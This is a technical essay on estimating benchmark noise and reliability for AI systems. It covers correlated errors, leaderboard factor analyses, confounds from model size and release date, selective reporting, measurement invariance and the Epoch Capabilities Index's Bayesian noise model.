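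But later results make chance an unlikely explanation. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate scales for mathematics and software engineering, which keep each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index but re-estimate each system's capability from the benchmarks in one domain. A system with a general value of 155 and a mathematics value of 160 performs on mathematics like a typical system with a general value of 160. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), Claude systems in most generations have done better on software engineering than their general values imply. Their shortfall in mathematics may be closing, since the mathematics values of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were both within one point of their general values.

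GPT-6 Astra has the opposite profile. Lee gives it a general value of 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, compared with 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but reached only 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 on this scale and GPT-5 is at 150, so the six-point gap between Astra's mathematics and software engineering values is almost a third of the gap between those two models.

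These gaps probably understate the specialisation, because the general index already includes the mathematics and software benchmarks. They can also be noisy, since Epoch AI requires only two benchmarks per domain.

When developers improve performance in one domain at the expense of another, the reliability estimate is most distorted for the benchmark that tests a different domain from the other two. Suppose that A and B test software engineering and C tests mathematics, and that a quarter of systems gain half a standard deviation on A and B but lose half on C. The triad formula gives reliabilities of 0.87, 0.67 and 0.39 for A, B and C, when the true values are 0.81, 0.64 and 0.49. C looks noisier than it is because the trade-off raises the correlation between A and B and lowers C's correlation with each of them.

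Epoch AI uses the second component to examine why a single dimension dominates. In what it calls the "deep" case, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and a developer can only raise or lower that ability. In the "contingent" case, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because customers want systems that can do everything and developers pay for each improvement. Benchmark scores look much the same in both cases, but the second component is slight evidence for the contingent one. Epoch AI suggests that developers' spending on specialised training data might be stronger evidence, although such training could still improve performance on other tasks. If the contingent case is right, correlated errors should be common, because every change in a developer's priorities will move scores on some group of benchmarks together.

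### Six statistical models of one leaderboard

Whole-benchmark scores can't show which questions cause a shared error. *AI Cartography*, by Hardy and colleagues, uses individual answers instead. The data came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, where Hugging Face tested openly available AI systems. The leaderboard had 4,287 entries up to March 2025 and about 88 million answers to questions from six benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, mathematics problems from MATH, IFEval (following instructions that a program can check) and MuSR (reasoning that combines many pieces of information).

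Hardy and colleagues compared six structures, each a hypothesis about which factors underlie the answers. Fitting them to all of the roughly 20,000 questions at once was not feasible, so they drew a small random set of questions from each benchmark, fitted all six structures to the correlations between those questions, and repeated this 400 times. They also refitted the structures after shuffling the benchmark labels among the questions. If a structure fits just as well with shuffled labels, its fit does not depend on which benchmark each question belongs to.

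The table gives the comparative fit index, which, like the Tucker–Lewis index, should usually be at least 0.95. The last column gives the median chance, for answers held out from the fitting, that the structure assigns a higher predicted probability to a correct answer than to a wrong one. Guessing would give 0.50.

| Structure | Factors | Fit | Fit with shuffled labels | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
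| Independent | One per benchmark, all unrelated | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| One factor | One for all questions | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Hierarchical | One per benchmark, driven by a general factor | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Correlated | One per benchmark, with any correlations | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Bifactor | A general factor and unrelated benchmark factors | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Correlated bifactor | A general factor and correlated benchmark factors | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.58 |

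The data clearly rule out independent benchmarks. They also count against a single factor, although a single factor achieves most of the fit, since adding five or more factors raises the fit only from 0.76 to between 0.80 and 0.89. None of the six structures fits well by the usual standard. Even under the bifactor structure, the predicted correlations typically differ from the observed ones by about 0.11. With thousands of AI systems, chance would account for only a few hundredths of that.

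Hardy and colleagues prefer the bifactor structure because it fits fairly well, predicts best and is simple to interpret. They use the correlated bifactor to check how far extra flexibility can improve the fit. But the difference between the two structures matters for the triad formula, because only the correlated version allows skills specific to different benchmarks to be related. The correlated version fitted significantly better in every repeated sample.

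With labels assigned at random, the correlated bifactor still had a fit of 0.87, better than the ordinary bifactor with the correct labels. This weakens the evidence for errors shared between benchmarks, because most of the correlated bifactor's advantage comes from its flexibility, or from links between questions that have little to do with which benchmark they belong to.

The correlated structure's poor predictions are also hard to interpret. Hardy and colleagues regard such results as a sign of overfitting, meaning that a flexible structure has fitted accidents of the data. However, the hierarchical structure is a restricted version of the correlated one, describing the relations between the six benchmark factors with six numbers instead of 15, and the two fit equally well. With thousands of systems, nine extra numbers should not reduce prediction from 0.89 to almost guessing. The problem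 may lie in how the factor scores were calculated, in which case the predictions are weak evidence against correlated benchmark factors.

### Links that remain

To find where each structure fails, Hardy and colleagues estimated how strongly the errors on pairs of questions would correlate if the structure allowed it. They averaged these estimates over the repeated samples so that a correlation would stand out only if it did not depend on a few unusual questions. The errors on some pairs remained correlated under every structure, even the best-fitting ones.

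Questions from different benchmarks were also generally more closely related than any of the six structures implied. The clearest exception was IFEval and MuSR, whose questions were less closely related than the structures implied. Shared errors on this leaderboard can therefore raise or lower correlations between benchmarks.

A likely source of correlated errors is a trait that affects a system's scores on several benchmarks, such as the way it formats answers or a preference for certain options in multiple-choice questions. Hardy and colleagues show that if a statistical model leaves out such a trait, the errors of every pair of affected questions correlate. Their covariance is the product of the trait's variance and its effects on the two questions. The formula at the start of this section is the case where a system either has the trait or does not.

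Their results include one possible source of correlated errors, the chat template, which presents each question as a turn in a conversation. After allowing for general capability, leaderboard entries that used one were 1.82 units higher on the factor specific to IFEval, but 1.03 lower on the one for MuSR and 0.66 lower on the one for GPQA. If half of the entries used a template, this would contribute 0.25 × 1.82 × (−1.03) = −0.47 to the covariance between the IFEval and MuSR factors, and +0.17 to the covariance between the MuSR and GPQA factors. The effect on whole scores would be smaller, because these figures are for the benchmark-specific factors.

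The negative figure is consistent with the weak relationship between IFEval and MuSR questions. Hardy and colleagues suggest that training systems to follow instructions may impair the more flexible reasoning that MuSR requires. The test format could be responsible instead. Most systems that use chat templates were also trained to follow instructions, and the data do not separate the two effects. The estimates for MuSR and GPQA also varied considerably with the choice of questions.

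Model size is a less likely cause of correlated errors. A tenfold increase in the number of parameters raised the general factor by 1.05 units and the MMLU-Pro factor by 0.52, but changed each of the other benchmark factors by 0.13 or less. Something that affects only one benchmark's error does not correlate that error with any other benchmark's.

In a separate analysis of whole-benchmark scores, Hardy and colleagues divided the variance among its sources. Differences in difficulty between the benchmarks accounted for 43%. Another 15% came from groups of systems with a shared architecture, contributor or tuning method that did unusually well or badly on particular benchmarks. A further 15% was unexplained. So about half of the variation that looks like benchmark error is tied to these groups. The analysis treats a group's strengths on different benchmarks as unrelated, so it can't show whether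 a group that does well on one tends to do well on another.

### What happened to the rankings

Hardy and colleagues also ranked the entries by their estimated general factor and compared this ranking with the leaderboard's. The rank correlation was 0.86, so the two rankings broadly agreed. But of the roughly 43 systems in the leaderboard's top 1%, only one was also in the top 1% by general factor, although about 90% were in the top 10%. Of the systems in the leaderboard's lowest 1%, 64% were also in the lowest 1% by general factor.

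Two rankings with a correlation of 0.86 will always disagree somewhat at the top, but if the scores behind both were normally distributed, about half of the top 1% would stay in the top 1%. Only one in 43 did, so something must affect the leading entries in particular. Tuning systems for the leaderboard's six benchmarks would have this effect, because it would raise their average scores more than their scores on the general factor.

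The method of estimation may be another reason, because the statistical model behind the new ranking also used each entry's size, type of tuning and contributor. Such estimates shift each system's value towards what is typical of similar systems, so two systems that gave identical answers can receive different values. Averaging over many samples of questions reduces chance error but does not remove this shift. The result is good evidence that the top of a leaderboard depends heavily on how one treats the errors, but measuring how many systems owe their place to correlated errors would require a ranking from the bifactor model without the additional information.

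The preferred model also doesn't guarantee a clean general factor. Hardy and colleagues acknowledge that in human data, bifactor models tend to exaggerate the general factor and absorb links between questions even when those links have other causes. Nobody has established whether the same happens with AI systems.

### Are these departures too small to matter?

These correlations between errors are small compared with the common factor. Epoch AI still considers general capability plus noise "a pretty good approximation". Ho and colleagues' single capability value explains, on average, 71% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% on those with more than 40. Correlated errors hardly matter for placing systems on a scale that runs from GPT-2 to the present.

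Shared errors matter much more for estimating noise, because they can be large relative to the error variance. A shared error of 0.10 is only 14% of the true correlation between A and B, but more than half of A's error variance of 0.19. The triad formula counts the shared part as capability, so its estimate of A's error variance is less than half the true value.

Correlated errors also matter more when the systems' capabilities are close together. For example, the group might be the leading systems, with capabilities that again have half the usual standard deviation, while all the errors, including the shared one, stay the same size.

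| Benchmark | True reliability, all systems | Estimate | True reliability, leading systems | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.12 |

Among the leading systems, almost half of A's variance is error, even though A appears to be a good measure of capability. These are also the systems people most want to rank. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by two points on the general index and trails it by three on software engineering, so which one ranks first depends on the benchmarks chosen. The reply therefore holds for long-run progress but not for the current leaders.

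### Choosing three benchmarks

Hardy and colleagues found links across benchmark names and categories, so these labels are a poor guide to which errors are independent. It is safer to compare where the questions come from, what form the answers take, who or what marks them, which software runs the test, and whether the answers were public when developers trained their systems. Two benchmarks that match on any of these may share an error. Recent or unpublished questions are preferable because systems are less likely to have seen the answers.

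Picking benchmarks that are as different as possible is risky because of developers' trade-offs. Computer operation and advanced mathematics, for example, have little in common, but they have opposite signs on Epoch AI's second component, so their errors are probably negatively correlated. Better candidates have a large weight on the first component and a small one on the second. GPQA Diamond, Aider polyglot and Balrog have weights of 0.30, 0.29 and 0.27 on the first, and none of them is among the seven benchmarks that dominate the second. They also differ in form, since GPQA Diamond asks multiple-choice science questions, Aider polyglot tests changes to computer code, and Balrog measures progress in games.

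This choice rests on data from systems that developers have since replaced, and many missing values in that data were filled in. An analyst comparing newer systems should repeat the component analysis and replace any benchmark on which most of those systems score near the maximum. Each replacement must also correlate clearly with the other two benchmarks, or the noise levels will be only weakly identified.

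Evaluators can also help keep errors independent. Within each benchmark, they should run every AI system with the same software, so that a developer's own tools do not raise its system's score. Between benchmarks, they should vary the software and the grader where possible. A system that suits one setup unusually well then gains on only one benchmark, so its advantage becomes independent error.

With several benchmarks of each kind, the analyst can compute separate averages for software, mathematics and a third kind, then apply the triad formula to the three averages. An error that only the software benchmarks share then affects only one average, so it can't inflate the correlations between them. A trade-off between software and mathematics would still lower the correlation between those two averages, so the third kind should be one that developers do not obviously sacrifice for either.

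## Can a collection of AI systems be treated as a sample?

Every correlation in the triad formula is computed over a collection of AI systems, so adding or removing systems can change the estimated noise even if the benchmarks stay the same. The collection consists of whatever systems developers chose to build, release and test during a few years of rapid progress, which is not a random sample.

### Two generations

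Suppose a collection contains two generations of AI systems in equal numbers. Within each generation, the scores on three benchmarks are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. But the newer generation averages three standard deviations higher on every benchmark.

In the pooled collection, each generation's average lies 1.5 standard deviations from the overall average. This raises the variance of each benchmark by 1.5² = 2.25, from 1 to 3.25, and each covariance from 0 to 2.25. Every correlation is therefore 2.25/3.25 = 0.69, and the triad formula gives each benchmark a reliability of 0.69. The best weighted score would have an apparent reliability of 0.87, about the same as in the running example, but it would rank the systems within either generation at random.

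A fourth benchmark of the same kind would not reveal the problem, because all the correlations would be equal and the tetrad conditions would hold. The one-factor model is correct here, since the scores share a common factor and have independent errors, but that factor has only two values, old and new. A histogram of the scores would show two humps in this example, but real systems are released steadily, so their scores would show no visible gap.

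The correlations depend on the mix of systems as well as the gap. If the newer generation made up only 10% of the collection, the gap would add 0.1 × 0.9 × 3² = 0.81 to each covariance, and the correlations would be 0.45.

The error variance is more stable than the reliability. It is 1 in both these collections and within a single generation. An analyst applying noise estimates to a different group of systems should therefore carry over the error variances, in fixed units, and not the reliabilities.

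Pooling two generations of AI systems works only if the newer generation's gains are proportional to the loadings. Suppose the running example describes each generation, and the newer one is three units more capable. In the pooled sample, the reliabilities of A, B and C rise to 0.93, 0.85 and 0.76, but the triad formula still gives the correct error variances of 0.19, 0.36 and 0.51. If developers instead neglected whatever C measures, so that the newer generation gained three standard deviations on A and B but only one on C, the formula would give 0.12, 0.43 and 0.64.

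Real collections have a milder form of this problem. Epoch AI thinks the problem partly explains some high correlations for METR's time horizons and FrontierMath, on which current systems do differ.

### Capability, size or release date?

The factor in the two-generation example could equally be called capability or release date, or size if the newer systems were also larger. Size may be a cause of the common factor, since more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a language model) may make a system more capable and thereby raise its scores. Size and release date become competing explanations if larger or newer systems score higher for some other reason, such as being more likely to have been trained on the questions.

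An analyst can partly test whether size affects scores only through capability. If it does, the correlations between size and the benchmarks must be proportional to the benchmarks' loadings, as in the earlier example of training computation. A clear departure from these proportions would mean that size affects some benchmarks directly.

The distinction matters to someone choosing between two systems released in the same month, who needs to know how reliable the benchmarks are within a generation. It also matters to a developer who plans to train a small system for longer, because such training would not raise the factor if the factor is only size. It doesn't matter to someone choosing between a new system and one that is three years old, since the new one will probably be better at everything.

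### Putting size into the statistical model

Kearns suspects that the general factors in earlier studies mostly stand in for size. To separate the two, he proposes a "structured capabilities model" with two levels:

capability = weight × log(number of parameters) + remainder

logit of score = sum of (loading × capability) + error

In this statistical model, capability depends on an AI system's size, and each benchmark measures capability with error. Ordinary factor analysis includes only the second relationship. The scaling laws that computer scientists use to predict performance from size don't account separately for each benchmark's error.

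Kearns fitted this model to the Open LLM Leaderboard scores discussed earlier, which cover 4,395 systems on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard. The systems had from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. Size alone explained 12% to 52% of the variance in scores, depending on the subtask. Removing its effect lowered the average rank correlation between subtasks from 0.64 to 0.48.

If size were equally related to every subtask, that drop would mean size explains about 31% of the variance on each, or roughly half of the variance the subtasks share. So size is an important part of the common factor, but systems of the same size still differ in ways that affect most subtasks.

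The next table compares the structured model with ordinary factor analysis, both with five factors and logit scores. RMSEA measures how far a model's predicted correlations are from the observed ones. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) falls as a model makes the data more probable and rises with each extra parameter. Lower values of both are better.

| Statistical model | Comparative fit index | RMSEA | AIC |
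|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary factor analysis | 0.984 | 0.062 | 222,038 |
| Structured capabilities model | 0.978 | 0.068 | 218,743 |

Ordinary factor analysis reproduces the correlations slightly better, but the structured model has the better AIC. Kearns concludes that the dominant general factor is illusory and is a proxy for size.

That conclusion seems too strong. The lower AIC means knowing a system's size helps predict its scores, which would also be true if size increased a real general capability. Size explained only 47% of the variance in the dominant factor. That factor also split in two after the logit transformation even when the model did not include size.

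Kearns also tested how well the model predicts scores on an unseen task. He left out each subtask in turn and estimated the systems' capabilities from the other 18. He then used the lowest-scoring 80% of systems to learn how these capabilities relate to the missing subtask, and predicted the top 20%'s scores on it. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for the principal components that Ruan and colleagues use, and 3.56 for size alone.

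The advantage over principal components is uncertain. The structured model did better on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but about 70% of the difference in average error comes from one, Temporal sequences. Kearns's significance test gave a p-value of 0.64. That test doesn't account for both methods predicting the same subtasks, but a paired test on the published errors still gives about 0.18. The comparison also left out ordinary factor analysis, so any advantage could come from allowing for benchmark error or from the logit scores, rather than from including size.

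The model that used size alone had three times the squared error of the structured model, so the subtasks share much more than size.

*AI Cartography* gives some evidence that size acts through a common factor. It measured how consistent the effect of size is across groups of systems and benchmarks, on a scale where 1 means perfectly consistent. The result was 0.97 for the general factor and 0.53 for ordinary benchmark scores, which means that the effect on those scores varies between groups by nearly as much as its own average.

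### The general factor over time

Krakauer studied release dates instead of size. His table covers 39 systems from February 2019 to December 2025 and 14 benchmarks, but only 42% of possible scores are available. Early systems lack scores on newer benchmarks, and recent systems often lack scores on older ones. Krakauer notes that the systems are not independent draws from a population, because developers design each one to improve on its predecessors.

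For the 19 systems with scores on all five main benchmarks, release date explained between 47% of the variance (on GSM8K) and 72% (on GPQA Diamond). Krakauer subtracted this trend from each benchmark and repeated the component analysis. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. All ten correlations between benchmarks remained positive, averaging 0.71, and parallel analysis still kept one factor. In the two-generation example, the same procedure would have left no correlation, so release date does not fully account for the common factor in these data.

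The figures also allow a rough check on the error variance. If the five benchmarks are equally good, a first component that explains 90% of the variance implies that error makes up 12.5% of the original variance. After removing the release-date trend, error makes up 29% of the remaining variance. If release date explains 60% of the original variance on average, error is 29% of the other 40%, or about 12% of the original. The two estimates nearly agree, as they should if newer systems score higher mainly because they have more of the common factor.

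Krakauer mainly claims that the general factor rose and then declined. The first component on the five benchmarks accounted for 92% of the variance among seven systems released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven released between April and September 2024. He attributes the fall to developers pursuing different designs and specialities, and argues that release date can't explain it because each period is so short.

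But the first period lasted a year, and Krakauer estimates that MATH scores rose by 34 points a year, so release date may have inflated the 92%. Average performance also rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, and scores closer to the ceiling correlate less even without specialisation. With only seven systems in each period, chance would commonly produce a difference of ten points or more. Specialisation may well have increased, but these data are weak evidence of it.

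When Krakauer instead added systems one at a time in order of release, without removing any, the first component on four benchmarks stayed above 90% throughout. The old systems kept the range of capability wide, which would hide a change among the newest ones. An analyst who wants to know how current systems differ should therefore analyse them separately from older ones, despite the smaller sample.

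Krakauer considers another result more important. The weights of the first component on five benchmarks rotated by 6.4 degrees when DeepSeek V3 was added to the collection, and he interprets this as a change in what it means for an AI system to be generally intelligent. But two sets of weights 6.4 degrees apart have a cosine of 0.99, so they would rank systems almost identically. Removing DeepSeek V3 from the final collection also rotates the weights by 5.6 degrees, so the rotation looks more like the influence of one unusual system than a change in the whole field.

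### Fine-tunes, merges and other relatives

The standard errors given earlier assume that each AI system provides independent evidence. This is far from true on the Open LLM Leaderboard. *AI Cartography* points out that many entries there are derived from a few base systems by fine-tuning (further training), merging (combining several systems' parameters) or quantization (storing the parameters less precisely). Treating these entries as independent makes results look too precise and pulls the estimated factors towards whatever distinguishes the largest families of related systems.

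The loss of precision can be severe. Suppose that 300 entries come from 30 base systems, with ten entries each, and that entries with the same base have 80% of the variance in every score in common. If scores follow a normal distribution, the variance of an estimated correlation is then larger than for 300 unrelated systems by a factor of

1 + 9 × 0.8² = 6.76

The 0.8 is squared because a correlation depends on products of two scores. The 300 entries therefore estimate correlations about as precisely as 44 unrelated systems would, and the typical error in A's estimated reliability is 0.13, not 0.05. Even with thousands more fine-tunes of the same 30 base systems, the collection would never match more than 47 unrelated systems.

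Ilić and Gignac removed near-duplicates for this reason. An analyst can also keep every entry but calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole families instead of individual entries. Deciding what counts as a family is difficult because entries can be related through their base system, their training data or the people who tuned them.

*AI Cartography* found that the contributor accounts for about 9% of the variance in scores, more than either architecture or type of tuning. Leaving out differences in difficulty between benchmarks, which do not affect how the systems rank, raises this share to about a sixth. The study warns against reading the share as a measure of people's skill, because "contributor" is a label built from the leaderboard's records and also reflects how well an entry is documented and whether someone later withdrew it.

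A contributor whose entries do well on every benchmark will raise the common factor. The entries may do well because the contributor makes more capable systems or because it tunes them for the leaderboard, and the total scores look the same in both cases.

### Selective release and reporting

Kearns also doubts that language models form a population in the usual sense, because developers may release only those that do well in internal tests. Such selection would distort the noise estimates. Suppose developers build systems like those in the running example but release only the half with the highest total on A, B and C. A released system that scores low on one benchmark must then score higher on the others, which weakens the correlations between benchmarks.

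| Benchmark | True reliability, all systems built | Reliability if only the range of capability narrowed | Estimate from released systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| B | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.12 |

The narrower range of capability lowers reliability by itself, but selection on the total makes B and C look much worse still.

Selective reporting can also make scores look more precise than they are. Suppose a developer tests five variants of a system that differ only by chance and publishes the best score. On average, that score is too high by 1.16 standard deviations of the chance error, but it has only about 45% of the variance of a single variant's score. If every developer did this, the error variance would appear to be less than half its true value.

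Kearns cites evidence that selective reporting has distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena. The Open LLM Leaderboard was partly protected from this because it ran every test with the same public software and made the results permanent, so contributors could not hide a bad result after submitting a system. They could still choose which systems to submit.

An analyst who only wants to describe how scores vary among existing systems can reasonably treat them as the whole population and ignore sampling error. The triad formula can still give wrong estimates, because it needs uncorrelated errors, and even errors that arise independently will happen to correlate somewhat in a small collection. With 30 systems, chance typically gives the errors of A and B a covariance of about 0.05 in either direction, half the size of the covariance from the shared multiple-choice skill in the earlier example.

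### Measurement invariance

Pooling different groups of systems also assumes that a benchmark works the same way in each group, which psychologists call measurement invariance. In the linear model, this means the loading, the error variance and the expected score at a given capability are the same in every group. *Position* (2025), which argues against testing AI systems with human tests, explains that if invariance fails, either the test is flawed or the thing it measures differs between the groups.

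Suppose two developers' systems are equally capable and equally varied, but benchmark C has a loading of 0.7 for one developer's systems and 0.2 for the other's, perhaps because the second developer trained heavily on similar questions. In an equal mix of the two, the triad formula still gives the correct reliabilities for A and B. For C it gives 0.20, although the true values are 0.49 for the first developer and 0.04 for the second.

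The expected score can also differ between groups, as it does for Claude systems in software engineering. In a pooled analysis, these differences are one source of the correlated errors described in the previous section.

Comparing groups of AI systems can reveal problems that a single group cannot. Three benchmarks in two groups provide twelve variances and covariances. If loadings and error variances are the same in both groups, there are seven unknowns: three loadings, three error variances and the variance of capability in the second group, measured in units set by the first group's variance. This leaves five conditions to test, compared with none when there is only one group.

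For example, suppose again that the errors of A and B have a covariance of 0.10, and that an analyst compares the full collection with a group of leading systems whose capabilities have half the standard deviation. The estimated loading of A is 1.46 times that of C in the full collection but 2.0 times among the leading systems. The true ratio is 1.29 in both, so the difference between the estimates would be a sign that something is wrong. But with 100 leading systems, the second estimate would typically be off by about 40%, so this test also needs a very large collection.

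There is little direct evidence about invariance between generations of AI systems. In Krakauer's analysis of four benchmarks, the weights on the first component were between 0.48 and 0.51 in the period to March 2024, and HumanEval's weight rose to 0.54 in the next period. Any set of benchmarks with similarly high correlations will have nearly equal weights, so the apparent stability of these weights is weak evidence about the loadings.

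More research compares AI systems with people, mostly using personality questionnaires. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, compared the factors behind answers to two established questionnaires in humans and three language models. They concluded that the questionnaires do not measure similar traits in the models, and that the models may not have these traits.

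A larger study, *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026), suggests one reason. It separated each respondent's answers into a trait and a response bias, such as a tendency to agree with any statement. The 20,993 people differed mainly in the trait, while the 56 language models differed mainly in the bias. According to a summary of the results in *GYROval* (2026), bias accounted for 9% to 16% of the variance in the people's answers and 81% to 90% in the models' answers.

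Questionnaires usually include statements that point in opposite directions, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". People who agree with one kind tend to disagree with the other, and the two kinds correlated at −0.69 to −0.82 in the human data. Among the language models, the correlations were +0.61 to +0.81. If an analyst applied the triad formula to three sets of statements that all point the same way, the language models would appear to have a strong common factor and little error, but the factor would mostly be a tendency to agree with statements regardless of content.

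Other questionnaire studies have found the same problem. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an earlier test of three language models in which the answers seemed consistent with one another, but the factor structure found in humans fitted them very badly. It also cites evidence that language models shift their answers towards what is socially desirable, and that the shift grows with capability. Such an error violates the assumption that errors are unrelated to capability.

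These findings may not carry over to benchmarks, because a system cannot find the right answer to a mathematics question by agreeing with everything. The nearest equivalent is probably a preference for certain options in multiple-choice questions, which matters less for systems that can usually identify the right answer. So the questionnaires are good evidence that AI systems can have a different error structure from humans, but not of how large the difference is on tests of ability.

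For ability tests, an analyst can check invariance one question at a time. A question shows differential item functioning if it is harder for one group than for another group of equal overall ability. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* looks for such questions in a school chemistry test and a university entrance exam by comparing human learners with six chatbots, two each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Subject experts then examine the questions it finds. This method can identify questions that are unusually easy or hard for chatbots, but six related systems are far too few to estimate loadings or error variances.

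Perfect invariance is rare even among people. *GYROval* notes that a widely used index of human values fails the invariance test across countries, and that researchers disagree about whether comparisons need the strictest form of invariance. The loadings and error variances matter most for estimating noise in AI benchmarks. If they differ between groups, the analyst can estimate them separately, provided each group has enough unrelated systems.

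## How do current capability indices estimate each benchmark's noise?

Until November 2026, the statistical model behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) had no separate noise level for each benchmark. The current version estimates one for every benchmark, along with the capabilities. Both versions use the logistic curve, with a slope for each benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

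### Least squares with a single noise level

Ho and colleagues fitted the 2025 version to 1,324 scores from 179 AI systems on 38 benchmarks, about 19% of the scores in a complete table. They left out systems with three or fewer scores. They chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimised the squared differences between observed and expected scores, plus a penalty on large parameter values.

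As in the linear model, the scores do not determine the scale's zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one benchmark, a common-sense test called WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1.

Least squares penalizes a 10-point miss equally on every benchmark, which is ideal if all benchmarks are equally noisy in percentage points. In the running example they nearly are, with typical errors of 8.7, 9.0 and 7.1 points. Weighting A, B and C as if these errors were equal gives a reliability of 0.873, compared with 0.875 for the best weights.

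The loss is larger when noise levels differ. Suppose two benchmarks have the same curve but typical errors of 5 and 15 points. Least squares effectively averages the two scores, which leaves a typical error of 7.9 points, worse than using the less noisy benchmark alone. Weighting the scores 9 to 1 in favor of the first would reduce the error to 4.7 points.

An analyst can estimate noise afterwards from the residuals, the differences between observed and expected scores. But residuals are too small on average, because the fitted curves and capabilities partly fit the errors. Ho and colleagues estimated 253 free quantities from their 1,324 scores, so without the penalty the average squared residual would be about 19% below the true error variance. Testing more systems would not remove this bias, because each new system adds a capability to estimate and the average system has only about seven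 scores.

Ho and colleagues' error bars are also hard to interpret. Each bar shows how far one system's capability can move from its best-fitting value before the total loss rises by 5%. If errors are independent and equal in size, that is about seven standard errors, whereas a 95% confidence interval extends about two in each direction. Adding scores for other systems would lengthen the bars, because 5% of the total loss would then be a larger amount. The bars can still show which estimates are least certain.

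Epoch AI later published 90% intervals for the index. The one for OpenAI's o3 ran from 145.3 to 148.5, around an estimate of 147.1.

### A noise level for each benchmark

Álvarez and Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, announced the current version on 4 November. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution for each unknown, which describes how plausible its possible values are before anyone looks at the data. It then combines the priors with the data to give a posterior distribution. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives this formula for the noise on benchmark b when the expected score is μ:

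standard deviation = 2σ_b × √(μ(1 − μ))

The parameter σ_b is the noise at an expected score of 50%. If σ_b is 10 percentage points, the noise is 8 points at an expected score of 80%, 4.4 at 95% and 2 at 99%.

The scores follow a Beta distribution, which covers only values between 0 and 1:

score ~ Beta(μk, (1 − μ)k), where k = (1 − 4σ_b²) / (4σ_b²)

The variance of this distribution is μ(1 − μ)/(k + 1). Since k + 1 equals 1/(4σ_b²), the variance is 4σ_b²μ(1 − μ), which agrees with the formula for the standard deviation.

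A test of 1/(4σ_b²) independent, equally difficult questions would have the same variance. A benchmark with a noise of 10 points therefore counts as 25 questions, regardless of how many it contains. Benchmark B in the running example has 200 questions, but with a typical error of 9 points it would count as only 31, because most of its error comes from a skill specific to that benchmark.

The formula describes how chance error shrinks near 0% and 100%, but the effect of a specific skill shrinks faster. The skill that earlier added 12 points at 50% added less than 2 at 95%, whereas under the formula, 12 points of noise at 50% would shrink only to 5 at 95%. If most noise comes from specific skills, the index therefore gives high scores too little weight.

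### Noise in units of capability

*A benchmark is a sensor* compares a benchmark to a sensor that works well only within a certain range. The post estimates each benchmark's noise from the residuals of Epoch AI's fitted curves, then divides it by the curve's slope to express it in ECI points.

For a system that scores 50% on FrontierMath Tier 4, this method gives an ECI of 161.6, plus or minus 0.75. A score of 95% gives an ECI of 176, plus or minus 4. The two estimates imply a slope of about 0.2 and noise of about 4 percentage points.

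The uncertainty at 95% is probably too high, because the method assumes the same noise along the whole curve. The post acknowledges that scores vary less near the ends. With Epoch AI's current noise formula, the uncertainty from a single score is

uncertainty in capability = 2σ_b / (slope × √(μ(1 − μ)))

This would give 1.7 points at a score of 95%, not 4, so saturation reduces precision less than the sensor calculation suggests.

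Epoch AI gives two benchmarks the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. The slope is 0.08 for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and 0.21 for the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI. If both had noise of 10 percentage points, a score of 50% would leave a model's capability uncertain by 5 ECI points on WeirdML and 1.9 on ARC-AGI. The slope has the same role as the loading in the linear model.

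A shallow slope has the advantage of keeping a benchmark useful over a wider range of capability. WeirdML's expected score rises from 20% to 80% over about 35 ECI points, compared with 13 for ARC-AGI. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains how this trade-off arises when designing a 1,000-question benchmark. Questions of equal difficulty measure a narrow range precisely, while questions of varied difficulty cover a wide range with less precision at each point.

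### Priors and anchors

The current ECI uses these priors, on a raw scale that Epoch AI later converts to ECI points. A quantity is log-normal if its logarithm is normally distributed, and "spread" is the standard deviation of that logarithm.

| Quantity | Prior | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Capability of each AI system | Uniform from −50 to 50 | None |
| Difficulty of each benchmark | Uniform from −50 to 50 | Difficulties add up to 0 |
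| Slope of each benchmark | Log-normal, median 1, spread τ_α | Slopes multiply to 1 |
| Noise of each benchmark, σ_b | Log-normal, median m, spread τ_σ | Between 0 and 0.5 |
| Typical noise, m | Log-normal, median 0.1, spread 0.5 | None |
| Spreads τ_α and τ_σ | Log-normal, median 0.5, spread 0.5 | None |

At the central values of these priors, 95% of benchmarks have noise between about 4 and 27 percentage points. The data can shift this range because the analysis also estimates the typical noise and its spread.

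The noise estimate for a benchmark with few scores therefore depends partly on data from the other benchmarks. By a rough calculation that treats capabilities as known, the prior supplies about 40% of the information on the noise of a benchmark with five scores, but only 5% for one with 40. This is reasonable for a new benchmark with typical noise, but the estimate will be too low for an unusually noisy one until many systems have taken it.

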